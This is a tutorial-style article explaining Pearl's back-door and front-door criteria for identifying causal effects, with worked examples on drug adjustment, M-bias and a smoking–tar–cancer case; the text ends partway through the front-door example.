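# The back-door and front-door criteria: identifying causal effects when confounders are unobserved

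## Causal graphs, interventions and identification

The back-door and front-door criteria are two tests of whether data gathered without an experiment are enough to determine the effect of one variable on another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published them in 1993 and 1995. Both deal with confounding, which occurs when a third variable influences both the treatment and the outcome. Comparing treated with untreated cases then mixes the effect of the treatment with the influence of the third variable. The back-door criterion identifies measured variables that remove the confounding when held fixed. The front-door criterion covers some cases in which nobody measured the third variable, by using a measured variable that lies between the treatment and the outcome. Both criteria start from a causal graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences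 B.

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) begins with an example from farming. An investigator wants to know how fumigating soil against eelworms affects oat yield. The farmers refuse randomisation and choose which plots to fumigate. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody recorded and which also affects this year's eelworms and the number of birds that eat them. A laboratory can count the eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. The main common cause is therefore unobserved, but several of its effects can be measured. Whether these data are enough to identify the effect of fumigation on yield depends on the arrows in the causal diagram, and working that out requires an exact definition of what the arrows mean.

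### Models, graphs and interventions

Each causal graph is based on a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable. The equation sets the variable's value as a function of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it) and a random disturbance, which represents everything the modeller left out. In Pearl's version the disturbances are independent of one another, so the modeller must include any omitted factor that influences two variables in the graph as a hidden variable. The functions can have any form. The assumptions lie in the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence that an arrow would only allow for.

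Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, give a model small enough to work by hand. With the letters changed, let D stand for a diet, B for a high body-mass index and C for high cholesterol, each either 0 or 1:

D = U₁  
B = D ⊕ U₂  
C = D ⊕ U₃

The operation ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The disturbances U₁, U₂ and U₃ equal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, respectively. The graph has two arrows, D → B and D → C.

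An intervention, written do(x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. It leaves every other equation and the distribution of the disturbances unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of the outcome y in the altered model, whereas P(y | x) is its probability in the original model among cases where X = x.

Conditional and interventional probabilities can differ. In the diet model, 41% of people with a high body-mass index (B = 1) have high cholesterol, against 36% of the rest. Setting B by intervention replaces only the equation for B and leaves those for diet (D) and cholesterol (C) unchanged. The share with high cholesterol is then 38% whether B is set to 1 or 0, so the whole gap comes from the diet and not from any effect of weight on cholesterol. For the diet itself, the two probabilities are equal. Among people who follow it, 70%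 have high cholesterol, and the share would also be 70% if everyone followed it.

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) shows why setting X to x can give a different average outcome from observing X = x. If the outcome is Y = f(X, U), where U is all the other influences on Y, then the average outcome under do(x) is f(x, U) averaged over the whole population's values of U. Under observation, the average is taken over the values of U found among cases with X = x. The two averages are equal if U is independent of X, but they generally differ if people with different values of X also tend to differ in U.

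The same operation can be expressed without structural equations. If the disturbances are independent, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's conditional distribution given its parents, here P(d) P(b | d) P(c | d). Intervening on B removes the factor P(b | d) and leaves P(d) P(c | d). Summing over the diet gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, as before.

### Chains, forks and colliders

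In larger graphs the algebra soon becomes unwieldy, and it is easier to follow paths. A path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. At each intermediate variable, the arrows form one of three patterns. The pattern determines whether association passes through that variable, and how this changes when an analyst conditions on the variable, that is, looks only at cases that share a value of it.

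In a chain, all the arrows point the same way, as in fumigant → surviving worms → yield. Fumigant and yield are associated along this path, and comparing only plots with the same number of surviving worms blocks the path. A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in B ← D → C, where a diet (D) affects both body-mass index (B) and cholesterol (C). Body-mass index and cholesterol are associated, but conditioning on the diet removes the association. Among people on the diet, the chance of high cholesterol is 0.7 whatever their body-mass index.

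A collider, a variable at which two arrowheads meet, behaves the opposite way. In Pearl's example, two fair coins are tossed independently, so knowing how the second fell doesn't help in guessing the first. If a witness truthfully reports that at least one coin landed tails, the chance that the first did rises from one half to two thirds. If we then learn that the second coin shows heads, the first must be tails, but if the second shows tails, the chance returns to one half. Conditioning on a common effect has made two independent causes dependent. Conditioning on a consequence of the collider can do the same. If the witness is merely more likely to speak up when there is a tail, the report still makes the coins dependent, but less strongly.

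A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them. X and Y are then independent given S in every distribution the model can generate, whatever its functions.

This is also the main point at which data can contradict a graph. For the chain Z → X → Y, Pearl counts seven causal assumptions, one for each missing arrow or missing correlation between disturbances. Observational data cannot test any of these assumptions individually, but together they imply that Z and Y are independent given X, which data can refute. Finding this independence does not prove that the chain is correct, because the fork Z ← X → Y implies it too.

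### What "identifiable" means

Suppose an analyst has a graph and knows the exact distribution of the measured variables. In Pearl's 1995 definition, an effect is identifiable if every positive distribution of those variables that is compatible with the graph yields exactly one value of P(y | do(x)). Equivalently, any two models that share the graph and agree on the measured distribution must also agree on the effect. The standard way to disprove identifiability is therefore to exhibit two models with the same graph and measured distribution but different effects, since more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. A later section gives such a proof for a hidden common cause.

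The graph is indispensable here because causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference*. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of structural models, meaning one that is topologically negligible.

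With a graph in hand, one case is easy. Let T be the set of parents of the treatment X. If all of them are measured, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) P(t).

In words: within each group of cases that share the same values of the parents, find how often the outcome occurs among those with X = x, then average over the groups in proportion to their size. This works because, once the parents are fixed, the only remaining source of variation in X is its own disturbance, which is independent of everything else that bears on Y. Within a group, nature has in effect randomised the treatment. The rest of the graph may be as complicated as it likes, and hidden variables elsewhere in it do no harm. The difficulty starts when a parent of the treatment is unmeasured, as last year's eelworms are. (Causal sufficiency, the assumption that every common cause of two measured variables is itself measured,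 rules this difficulty out by decree.)

Even when all common causes of treatment and outcome are measured, identifying the effect requires positivity, meaning that each treatment option has a positive probability at every level of those causes that occurs in the population. Suppose doctors give a drug to every severely ill patient and to half of the mildly ill ones, and severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. Two models that differ only in whether untreated severe patients always or never recover would fit the data equally well, because the data contain no such patients. If severe cases make up 30% of the population, the models' predicted recovery rates with the drug withheld from everyone would differ by 30 percentage points.

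Positivity excludes this situation by requiring that every combination of values a formula uses have probability above zero. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) show that the effect in a three-variable graph of this sort is unidentifiable without a positivity condition. It becomes identifiable if each value of the treatment can occur in every group that exists, which is a weaker condition than the usual textbook requirement that every combination of all the measured variables be possible. But some positivity condition is nearly always necessary. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) contains a graph for which the standard methods return "identifiable" even though, without positivity, two models with the same measured distribution give different effects.

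How much positivity is needed depends on the identification formula. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, give an example in which the graph allows adjustment for either of two variables, but the data permit only one of the adjustments. Some study designs, such as regression discontinuity, deliberately violate positivity by assigning treatment deterministically. Cai, Kalavasis and Mamali (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, investigate which conditions can replace positivity in that setting.

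Strict positivity also cannot hold when a measured variable is a fixed function of its parents. In Chen and Darwiche's example, the country determines the legal driving age, so every age but one has probability zero given the country. However, Chen and Darwiche prove that knowing a variable is a fixed function of its parents can make some otherwise unidentifiable effects identifiable.

### Hidden variables as two-headed arrows

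Analysts rarely know how many hidden variables there are, or how they connect. Latent projection makes most of that detail unnecessary by turning a graph with hidden variables into one over the measured variables alone. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, state the two rules for its edges. The new graph has an arrow from V to W if the original has a directed path from V to W on which every variable in between is hidden. It has a two-headed arrow between V and W if the original has a path between them with arrowheads pointing into both V and W, on which every variable in between is hidden and none of these is a collider.

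In the eelworm example, the hidden variables are last year's worms and the birds. Last year's worms influence the farmer's choice, the worm count before treatment and, through the birds, the count at the end of the season. The projection therefore has three two-headed arrows, one between each pair of those three measured variables. Blocking works as before, and each end of a two-headed arrow counts as an arrowhead.

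The projection loses very little of importance. Richardson and colleagues prove that it keeps every d-separation among the measured variables. According to *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020), two graphs with different hidden variables but the same projection also have the same identifiable effects, computed by the same formulas. The projection can lose inequalities that the hidden structure imposes on the data. The three two-headed arrows above, for instance, could come from one cause shared by all three variables or from three separate causes, each shared by two variables.

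In Pearl's fumigant example, the five measured variables suffice to compute the total effect on yield, although the farmers' reason for fumigating is unrecorded. Identifiability depends on which variables the hidden common causes affect, not on how many there are. If an added hidden cause affects both the end-of-season worm count and the yield, the effect is no longer identifiable. If it instead affects the count just after treatment and the yield, the original formula still holds.

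### From identification to estimation

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the measured variables. Real samples are finite, which Pearl lists among the limitations of the 1995 paper. In *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) consider a treatment, an outcome and one measured common cause that varies continuously. Positivity holds and the effect is identifiable, but without further assumptions no estimator is uniformly consistent. This means that no sample size guarantees a given accuracy across all the distributions the assumptions allow.

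One of their simulations shows how this happens. They divide the range of the common cause into a hundred times as many bins as there are observations. The probabilities of treatment and of the outcome are both 0.9 in every other bin and both 0.1 in the rest. The treatment has no effect, yet these probabilities imply that the outcome occurs in 82% of the treated and 18% of the untreated. Comparing cases within bins would remove the gap, but hardly any bin holds two cases to compare. Estimators that used the true probabilities of treatment had clearly smaller errors than those that did not, and an experimenter who randomises knows these probabilities by design. The example is extreme. Estimation becomes feasible again under smoothness assumptions, which are often reasonable but are not supplied by the graph.

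The economist Guido Imbens makes a broader complaint in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020), that the graphical literature concentrates on identification and offers little help with building the model beforehand or with estimation afterward. The lack of help with building the model seems the more serious problem. Statisticians have many tools for estimation, but a wrong graph can yield a well-defined formula for the wrong quantity, and Pearl accepts that observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in the graph.

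### Potential outcomes and ignorability

Imbens and most economists use a different notation, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Its basic object is the potential outcome Yₓ, the value the outcome would take for a given individual if the treatment were x. In a structural model, Yₓ is the solution for Y after do(x), whereas Rubin's approach starts from Yₓ and needs no underlying model. The rule connecting potential outcomes to the data is that Yₓ equals the observed Y for anyone whose treatment actually was x.

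The assumption that does the work of a graph is conditional ignorability. Given a set S of measured variables, the potential outcome Yₓ is independent of the treatment people actually received. Two steps then lead to an adjustment formula:

By the law of total probability, P(Yₓ = y) = Σₛ P(Yₓ = y | s) P(s). By ignorability, this equals Σₛ P(Yₓ = y | x, s) P(s). Because Yₓ = Y wherever X = x, this in turn equals Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s).

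This is the earlier formula with S in place of the treatment's parents. The two languages are equivalent in that each can express the other's models. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) warns that this equivalence holds between the formalisms, not between any two given models. An analyst who posits potential outcomes and separately draws a graph still has to assume that the two match.

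Whether graphs or potential outcomes are the better language depends partly on the problem. Imbens points out that some useful assumptions, such as monotonicity (roughly, that encouraging people to take a treatment never deters anyone from taking it), are easier to state with potential outcomes, and that many economic studies involve too few variables to need a graph. Pearl objects that hardly anyone can judge directly whether a hypothetical outcome is independent of the actual treatment, conditional on, say, age and income. This objection is hard to answer when a graph has a dozen variables, and the back-door criterion replaces that judgement with a check of the graph's paths.

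## The back-door criterion: choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for all the parents of a treatment identifies its effect, but analysts have rarely measured all of them. The back-door criterion tests whether another set of measured variables will do instead. A set Z satisfies the criterion for a treatment X and an outcome Y if it meets two conditions:

- No member of Z is a descendant of X.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

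Paths with an arrow into X are the back-door paths. Z may contain one variable, several, or none at all if every back-door path is already blocked. Pearl proves that whenever Z meets both conditions, the effect is identifiable and equals

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The proof can start from the formula for the treatment's parents, T. Splitting each group of cases further by the value of Z gives

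P(y | do(x)) = Σ_t P(y | x, t) P(t) = Σ_t Σ_z P(y | x, t, z) P(z | x, t) P(t).

Since Z contains no descendants of X, it is independent of X once the parents are fixed, so P(z | x, t) = P(z | t). Since Z blocks the back-door paths, the parents carry no information about Y beyond what X and Z already provide, so P(y | x, t, z) = P(y | x, z). With both substitutions, the sum becomes

Σ_z P(y | x, z) Σ_t P(z | t) P(t) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

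The parents have dropped out of the formula, so it doesn't matter whether anyone measured them.

The blocking condition keeps the causes of the treatment from distorting the comparison within each group. The criterion also excludes descendants of X from Z because, if X could change Z, an intervention on X would move cases between groups, and the group sizes in the data would be the wrong weights. The formula also requires positivity, which is hard to satisfy in neural networks, as a later section explains.

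### A worked example

Suppose half of all patients with a disease are severely ill. Doctors prefer to give a drug to severe cases, and severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery.

| | Share of patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The raw comparison makes the drug look harmful. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated patients, so the recovery rate among the treated is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. Severe cases make up only 20% of the untreated patients, whose recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70.

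The only back-door path is treatment ← severity → recovery, and adjusting for severity blocks it. The back-door formula weights the recovery rate in each severity group by that group's share of all patients. If everyone took the drug, a fraction 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 of patients would recover, and if nobody did, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 would. The drug therefore raises recovery by 10 percentage points, even though the raw recovery rate is 20 points lower among treated patients than untreated ones. Both comparisons use the same recovery rates within severity groups, but the raw one weights them by P(z | x) and the adjusted one by P(z).

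### Which variables are enough

A variable can belong in an adjustment set without being a common cause of treatment and outcome. Suppose wealth influences recovery, and influences treatment only through the choice of hospital. The back-door path is then treatment ← hospital ← wealth → recovery, and adjusting for the hospital blocks it even if nobody recorded wealth. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, give this pattern and the one in which the measured variable lies between the hidden cause and the outcome. They add that a variable that causes both the treatment and a mediator also confounds the total effect.

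Intuition often fails when there are several variables one could adjust for. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, describe a study of whether antihistamines affect asthma in schoolchildren. In their graph, air pollution influences antihistamine use and airway reactivity, sex influences reactivity and asthma, and reactivity influences antihistamine use and asthma. They showed this graph to colleagues and students and asked for the smallest set of adjustment variables that would remove the confounding. By far the most common answer was reactivity alone, since it lies on the paths from pollution to asthma and from sex to antihistamines.

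That answer is wrong because reactivity is also a collider. Conditioning on it opens the path antihistamines ← pollution → reactivity ← sex → asthma. Adding either pollution or sex to the adjustment set closes the path.

A graph can therefore have several adjustment sets, sometimes with no variable in common. The analyst can choose the one that is cheapest to measure or gives the most precise estimate. For precision, Cinelli and colleagues recommend variables close to the outcome, because adjusting for them removes noise from the outcome, while adjusting for variables close to the treatment removes variation in the treatment that the comparison needs.

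### How adjustment does harm

The drug example also shows what happens when an analyst adjusts for a mediator. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but Z is a complication that the drug tends to cause instead of severity before treatment. The graph is then treatment → complication → recovery, plus a direct arrow from treatment to recovery. Nothing confounds the comparison, so the raw figures are correct and the drug lowers recovery by 20 points. Adjusting for the complication would again give a benefit of 10 points, because it removes the harm the drug does by causing complications. The data are identical in both situations, and which answer is right depends only on the direction of the arrow between treatment and Z.

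Adjusting for a consequence of a mediator removes part of the treatment's effect from the estimate. In the linear models that Cinelli and colleagues use, suppose the treatment influences a mediator, the mediator influences both the outcome and the adjusted variable, and each link has a standardised strength of 0.7. The true effect is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but the adjusted estimate is about 0.33.

Adjusting for a collider causes a different error by creating an association that was not there. Uterine bleeding is a collider when both oestrogen treatment and endometrial cancer can cause it. According to Greenland and colleagues, some researchers studying whether oestrogen causes this cancer compared women with the same bleeding status, hoping to correct for the fact that bleeding leads to diagnosis. This adjustment drastically reduced the association between oestrogen and cancer. Greenland and colleagues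 think bias from the adjustment is the more plausible explanation for most of the drop. If so, adjusting for more variables could not have removed the bias, because the treatment and the outcome themselves caused the bleeding.

Sometimes the second cause of the collider is hidden. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of non-smokers die more often. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that birth weight is a collider, affected by both smoking and unmeasured risks such as birth defects or malnutrition. If a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something other than smoking must have caused it, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

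Restricting a study to certain cases also counts as conditioning. Cinelli and colleagues apply this to records, some of them of soldiers, suggesting that men in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States became shorter while nutrition improved. If tall men had better prospects in civilian work, height influenced who enlisted, so a sample of soldiers can give a biased estimate of the effect of nutrition on height.

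Adjusting for a variable can increase bias even if the variable is neither a collider nor a descendant of the treatment. Suppose Z influences only the treatment, while a hidden common cause influences both treatment and outcome. Adjusting for Z cannot remove the confounding, and in linear models it multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − λ²), where λ is the standardised strength of the arrow from Z to the treatment. At λ = 0.7 the bias nearly doubles. The bias grows because holding Z fixed removes variation in the treatment that is unrelated to the hidden cause, so the hidden cause accounts for a larger share of what remains.

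### M-bias and the dispute over its size

The most controversial case is a collider that precedes the treatment. In the path X ← U₁ → M ← U₂ → Y, U₁ and U₂ are independent hidden causes and M is a measured variable. The path is blocked at M unless an analyst conditions on M, which opens it and biases the estimate. This error is called M-bias because the path looks like the letter M when drawn with the hidden causes on top. M looks like an ordinary confounder because it precedes the treatment and is associated with both treatment and outcome.

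Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, construct an extreme example. U₁ and U₂ are biased coins with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 of equalling 1, and M equals 1 when exactly one of them does. U₁ raises the probability of treatment from 0.1 to 0.9. U₂ determines what the treatment does: it raises the probability of the outcome from 0.1 to 0.9 if U₂ = 0, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 if U₂ = 1. Averaged over everyone, the effect is 16 percentage points, which the raw comparison recovers exactly. Adjusting for M gives about 6 points. (The article prints both effects as negative, but its own probabilities make them positive.)

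They also cite a study that included only children of non-diabetic mothers and examined whether very preterm birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. A mother's socio-economic status might influence both preterm delivery and her own diabetes, and her genes might influence both her diabetes and her child's. Her diabetes would then be the middle variable of an M-shaped graph, and selecting on it would open the path between preterm birth and the child's diabetes.

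The graphical analysis contradicted established advice. Rubin and the statistician Paul Rosenbaum had recommended adjusting for essentially everything measured before treatment, because each extra variable seemed to make ignorability more plausible. Pearl (2009) recounts that he and two other researchers each wrote to *Statistics in Medicine* to explain M-bias. Rubin rejected all three letters as based on an "unprincipled and confused theoretical perspective".

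Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, moved the argument from whether M-bias exists to how large it is. They use a linear model with standardised variables in which the treatment has no effect. Let a and b be the strengths of the arrows from U₁ to the treatment and to M, and let c and d be those from U₂ to M and to the outcome. The raw estimate is correctly zero, and the estimate adjusted for M is

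−abcd / (1 − a²b²).

The numerator is the product of four strengths, each below one, so the bias is small when the links are weak. If all four strengths are 0.3, the bias is about 0.008 in size, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary common cause with two links of 0.3. The bias grows quickly as the links get stronger. It is 0.07 when all four strengths are 0.5 and 0.32 when they are 0.7, which is close to the largest value possible with four equal strengths.

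Ding and Miratrix also doubt that the exact M-structure is common. U₁ and U₂ are often traits of the same person, so they are unlikely to be independent. If they are correlated, the raw estimate is biased too, and adjusting for M can help. When a, b, c and the correlation are all 0.2, adjustment reduces the bias by about 29%. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is generally better.

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepts the analysis but draws the opposite conclusion, that indiscriminate adjustment is likely to introduce appreciable bias. Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, grant that adjustment induces bias in an exact M-structure but maintain that the bias is generally small. The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about how strong hidden links usually are, which no formula can settle. *The magnitude and direction of collider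 bias for binary variables* (2016) still described the practical importance of M-bias as a matter for debate.

If M also influences the outcome directly, the estimate is biased whether or not the analyst adjusts for M. Without adjustment, the path X ← U₁ → M → Y stays open. Adjusting for M closes that path but opens the one through U₂. By the formulas of Cinelli and colleagues, if the four original links are each 0.3, adjusting reduces the bias once the direct influence of M exceeds about 0.09. This supports Ding and Miratrix's position when the hidden links are weak, but the analyst cannot observe those links.

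A more selective rule avoids pure M-bias without requiring knowledge of the whole graph. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises adjusting only for pre-treatment variables that cause the treatment, the outcome or both, provided that some adjustment set exists. In the pure M-structure, M causes neither, so the rule excludes it. The rule is supported by a proof and seems a better default than adjusting for everything.

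### The complete adjustment criterion

The proof comes from Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, first published in 2010. They wanted to find every set for which the adjustment formula works, because the back-door criterion misses some. Suppose a drug influences both a patient's later drinking and an outcome, but the drinking begins too late to affect the outcome. The back-door criterion rejects drinking because it is a descendant of the treatment. But given the treatment, drinking carries no information about the outcome, so P(y | x, z) = P(y | x) and the formula still returns the right answer. This is useful if the analyst doesn't know whether the drinking came before the drug and confounded the comparison, or came after it, because adjusting for drinking is correct in both cases.

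The complete criterion replaces the ban on all descendants of the treatment with a narrower one. Call a path from X to Y causal if all its arrows point from X towards Y. For a single treatment, Z is a valid adjustment set if and only if:

- Z contains no variable that lies on a causal path after X, and no descendant of such a variable.
- Z blocks every path from X to Y that is not causal.

The criterion also excludes consequences of the outcome, because the outcome lies on every causal path. To prove that every valid adjustment set satisfies the criterion, Shpitser and colleagues take any set that violates a condition, keep only the part of the graph responsible for the violation, and make all other variables independent. They then choose probabilities for which the adjustment formula gives the wrong effect. A set that violates the criterion may still give the correct effect for some particular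 distribution, for instance if two biases cancel, but the graph does not guarantee it.

If a valid set exists, removing the descendants of the treatment from it leaves a set that satisfies the back-door criterion. For a single treatment, some set therefore satisfies the criterion whenever adjustment is possible, although not every valid set does. The adjustment formula is valid in every model with a given graph exactly when conditional ignorability holds in every such model, so no weaker assumption could justify adjustment on the basis of the graph alone. If any valid set exists, the analyst may also adjust for all causes of the treatment or outcome except the treatment itself and the variables on causal paths between the two. The textbook's rule rests on this result and so presupposes that a valid set exists, but none does in the variant of the M-structure where M influences the outcome.

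### When the graph is only partly known

All these tests require a graph, but analysts may not know which way some arrows point or where hidden common causes lie. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (Perković, Textor and colleagues, 2016) extends the complete criterion to diagrams that each represent a class of graphs implying the same independences. In such a diagram, the direction of an edge may be undetermined, and two variables joined by an arrow may also share a hidden common cause. A set passes the extended test only if it is valid for every graph in the class.

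The test keeps the two conditions of the complete criterion but applies them cautiously, forbidding any variable that might be a descendant of something on a causal path. It adds a condition on the diagram itself, called amenability, which requires every path that might be causal to begin with a "visible" arrow out of the treatment. An arrow is visible if its direction is certain and the two variables it joins cannot share a hidden common cause. If hidden variables are allowed, a diagram with a single arrow X → Y fails this condition because the arrow could represent a pure effect or an effect mixed with confounding, and no adjustment set is right for both.

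Measuring one more variable, V, can make the arrow from X to Y visible. Suppose V has an arrow into X and no edge to Y. If X and Y shared a hidden cause, V and Y would be associated through X if the analyst didn't condition on X, and through the hidden cause if the analyst did, because X would be a collider on that path. The diagram would then need an edge between V and Y, so the absence of that edge rules out the hidden cause. Whether data can justify leaving out the edge depends on faithfulness, which a later section covers.

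The method of Perković and colleagues finds a set that satisfies the criterion whenever one exists, and they have implemented it in free software. They also supplied the missing proofs for Shpitser's revision of the 2010 criterion, which he had made in an unpublished addendum.

### Hidden common causes

The worked example assumed that severity was the only common cause of treatment and recovery. Suppose instead that the drug does nothing and that patients recover if, and only if, they have a trait nobody recorded. Among severe patients, 38% have the trait, and doctors treat about 84% of those and 77% of the rest. Among mild patients, 82% have it, and doctors treat about 22% of those and 11% of the rest. These figures reproduce the original table, so adjusting for severity still gives a benefit of 10 points even though the true effect is zero.

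No adjustment set can correct this, because the hidden trait is the only variable on the back-door path between treatment and recovery. More patients would not help either, since both accounts predict the same data. Larger graphs have the same problem. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) presents three graphs with different hidden variables that imply the same dependences and independences among three measured variables. An analyst who can put a limit on how strong the hidden influence is may still obtain bounds on the effect, as a later section shows.

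Researchers can measure how much bias remains after adjustment by comparing the adjusted estimate with the result of a randomised trial. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two studies, which differed only in how people were allocated to mathematics or vocabulary training. The first study allocated them at random, while the second let them choose. All participants took tests in both subjects. Before the training, the researchers carefully measured variables that might predict people's choices. Adjusting for these variables with ordinary linear regression removed 84–94% of the bias in the second study, judged against the randomised results.

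This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew in advance that they would need to explain the choice of training and collected data for that purpose, whereas many observational studies rely on records kept for other purposes. They also needed the randomised half to calculate how much bias was left.

### Where adjustment runs out

There may be no valid adjustment set even when a variable on every back-door path is measured. In an example from Perković and colleagues, a measured variable C influences the outcome Y and shares a hidden cause with the treatment X, so the analyst must adjust for C. But C also shares a hidden cause with a mediator, which makes C a collider on the path X ↔ C ↔ mediator → Y. Adjusting for C opens this path, and no adjustment set exists because only adjusting for the mediator, which is forbidden, could close it again.

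The eelworm study has the same difficulty in a simpler form. The end-of-season worm count is the only measured variable on the back-door path through last year's worms and the birds, but it also lies on a causal path from fumigation to yield. Adjusting for it would remove part of the effect, but leaving it out would keep the back-door path open.

Pearl points out that when no permitted variable can block a back-door path, adjustment is ruled out but the effect may still be identifiable, as it is in the eelworm study. His formula for that study uses the worm counts taken after treatment, despite the common warning against adjusting for anything the treatment affects. It does this by combining two or more stages of adjustment instead of adjusting for everything at once.

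## The front-door criterion: using a mediator when the confounder is hidden

The eelworm study needs several measurements to get around its hidden common causes. The front-door criterion covers the simplest case where the same strategy works. Pearl illustrates it with smoking. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes people crave nicotine and also causes lung cancer. No adjustment set can remove this confounding. But if researchers can measure the tar in each person's lungs, they can still identify the effect of smoking on cancer, provided that smoking causes cancer only through tar and the gene influences tar only by making people smoke.

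In the graph smoking → tar → cancer, a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer. The gene distorts a direct comparison of smokers with non-smokers. It does not distort the effect of smoking on tar, and an analyst can remove its influence from the effect of tar on cancer. Combining these two effects gives the effect of smoking on cancer.

### The conditions and the formula

A set of measured variables M satisfies the front-door criterion for a treatment X and an outcome Y if:

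- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, so X affects Y only through M.
- No back-door path from X to M is open.
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

In the 1995 article, Pearl requires "no back-door path" between X and M, without the word "open". Read literally, this would rule out the smoking graph, which contains the path smoking ← gene → cancer ← tar. But cancer is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on cancer, and Pearl's derivation relies on it being blocked.

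When M meets all three conditions, the effect is identifiable and equals

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

In the formula, x is the treatment value the intervention imposes, while x′ runs over the values people actually had. The formula also needs positivity for every combination of m and x′ that it uses.

### Two back-door adjustments in sequence

The derivation applies the back-door formula twice. Since no back-door path from X to M is open, the effect of X on M needs no adjustment:

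P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).

The effect of M on Y does need one, because the path M ← X ← U → Y is open, where U is the hidden cause. X blocks it, and X is not a descendant of M, so X is a valid adjustment set:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

In this step smoking, the treatment in the original question, is merely a variable to adjust for.

It remains to join the two results. Once an intervention has set X, the hidden cause no longer influences X, so no open back-door path connects M with Y. Observing that M equals m then tells us as much about Y as setting M to m would. And since X affects Y only through M, the value of X makes no further difference once M is set. Therefore

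P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(m)),

and substituting the two earlier results gives the front-door formula.

One can also start from the formula an analyst would use if U were measured and then eliminate U. That formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u).

Only the inner sum involves U. Splitting the population by actual treatment gives P(u) = Σ_x′ P(u | x′) P(x′). Among people with the same treatment, M carries no information about U, so P(u | x′) = P(u | m, x′). Given M and U, the treatment carries no further information about Y, so P(y | m, u) = P(y | m, x′, u). With these substitutions, the sum over u reduces to P(y | m, x′), which doesn't involve U. The derivation doesn't depend on the number or nature of the hidden causes, so the analyst doesn't need to know what they are.

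### The linear version

If every relationship is linear, the formula becomes a product of two regression coefficients. Let

M = aX + e₁  
Y = bM + cU + e₂

where U also influences X, and the disturbances e₁ and e₂ are independent of X, of U and of each other. One extra unit of X adds a to M, and each unit of M adds b to Y, so the effect of X on Y is ab. Regressing M on X gives a. Regressing Y on M and X together gives b as the coefficient of M, because among people with the same X, M varies only through e₁, which has nothing to do with U. That second regression also produces a coefficient for X, but this is not an effect. It reflects only what X reveals about U.

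The estimate of b depends entirely on e₁. If X determined M completely, e₁ would be zero, M and X would always move together, and no regression could separate them. A front-door mediator must therefore respond to the treatment but also vary for other reasons, and those reasons must be unrelated to the hidden cause.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a population carries the gene. Among carriers 80% smoke, and among everyone else 20% do. Tar builds up in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, with or without the gene. The probability of cancer is 0.1, plus 0.2 for people with tar, plus 0.5 for carriers of the gene. (These rates are far too high for real cancer, but they make the arithmetic easy.)

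In the raw data, 68% of smokers and 22% of non-smokers develop cancer, a gap of 46 percentage points. The true effect of smoking is only 16 points, because 53% of people would develop cancer if everyone smoked and 37% would if nobody did.

An analyst who cannot observe the gene has these cancer rates to work with:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar | 70% | 40% | 55% |
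| No tar | 50% | 20% | 35% |

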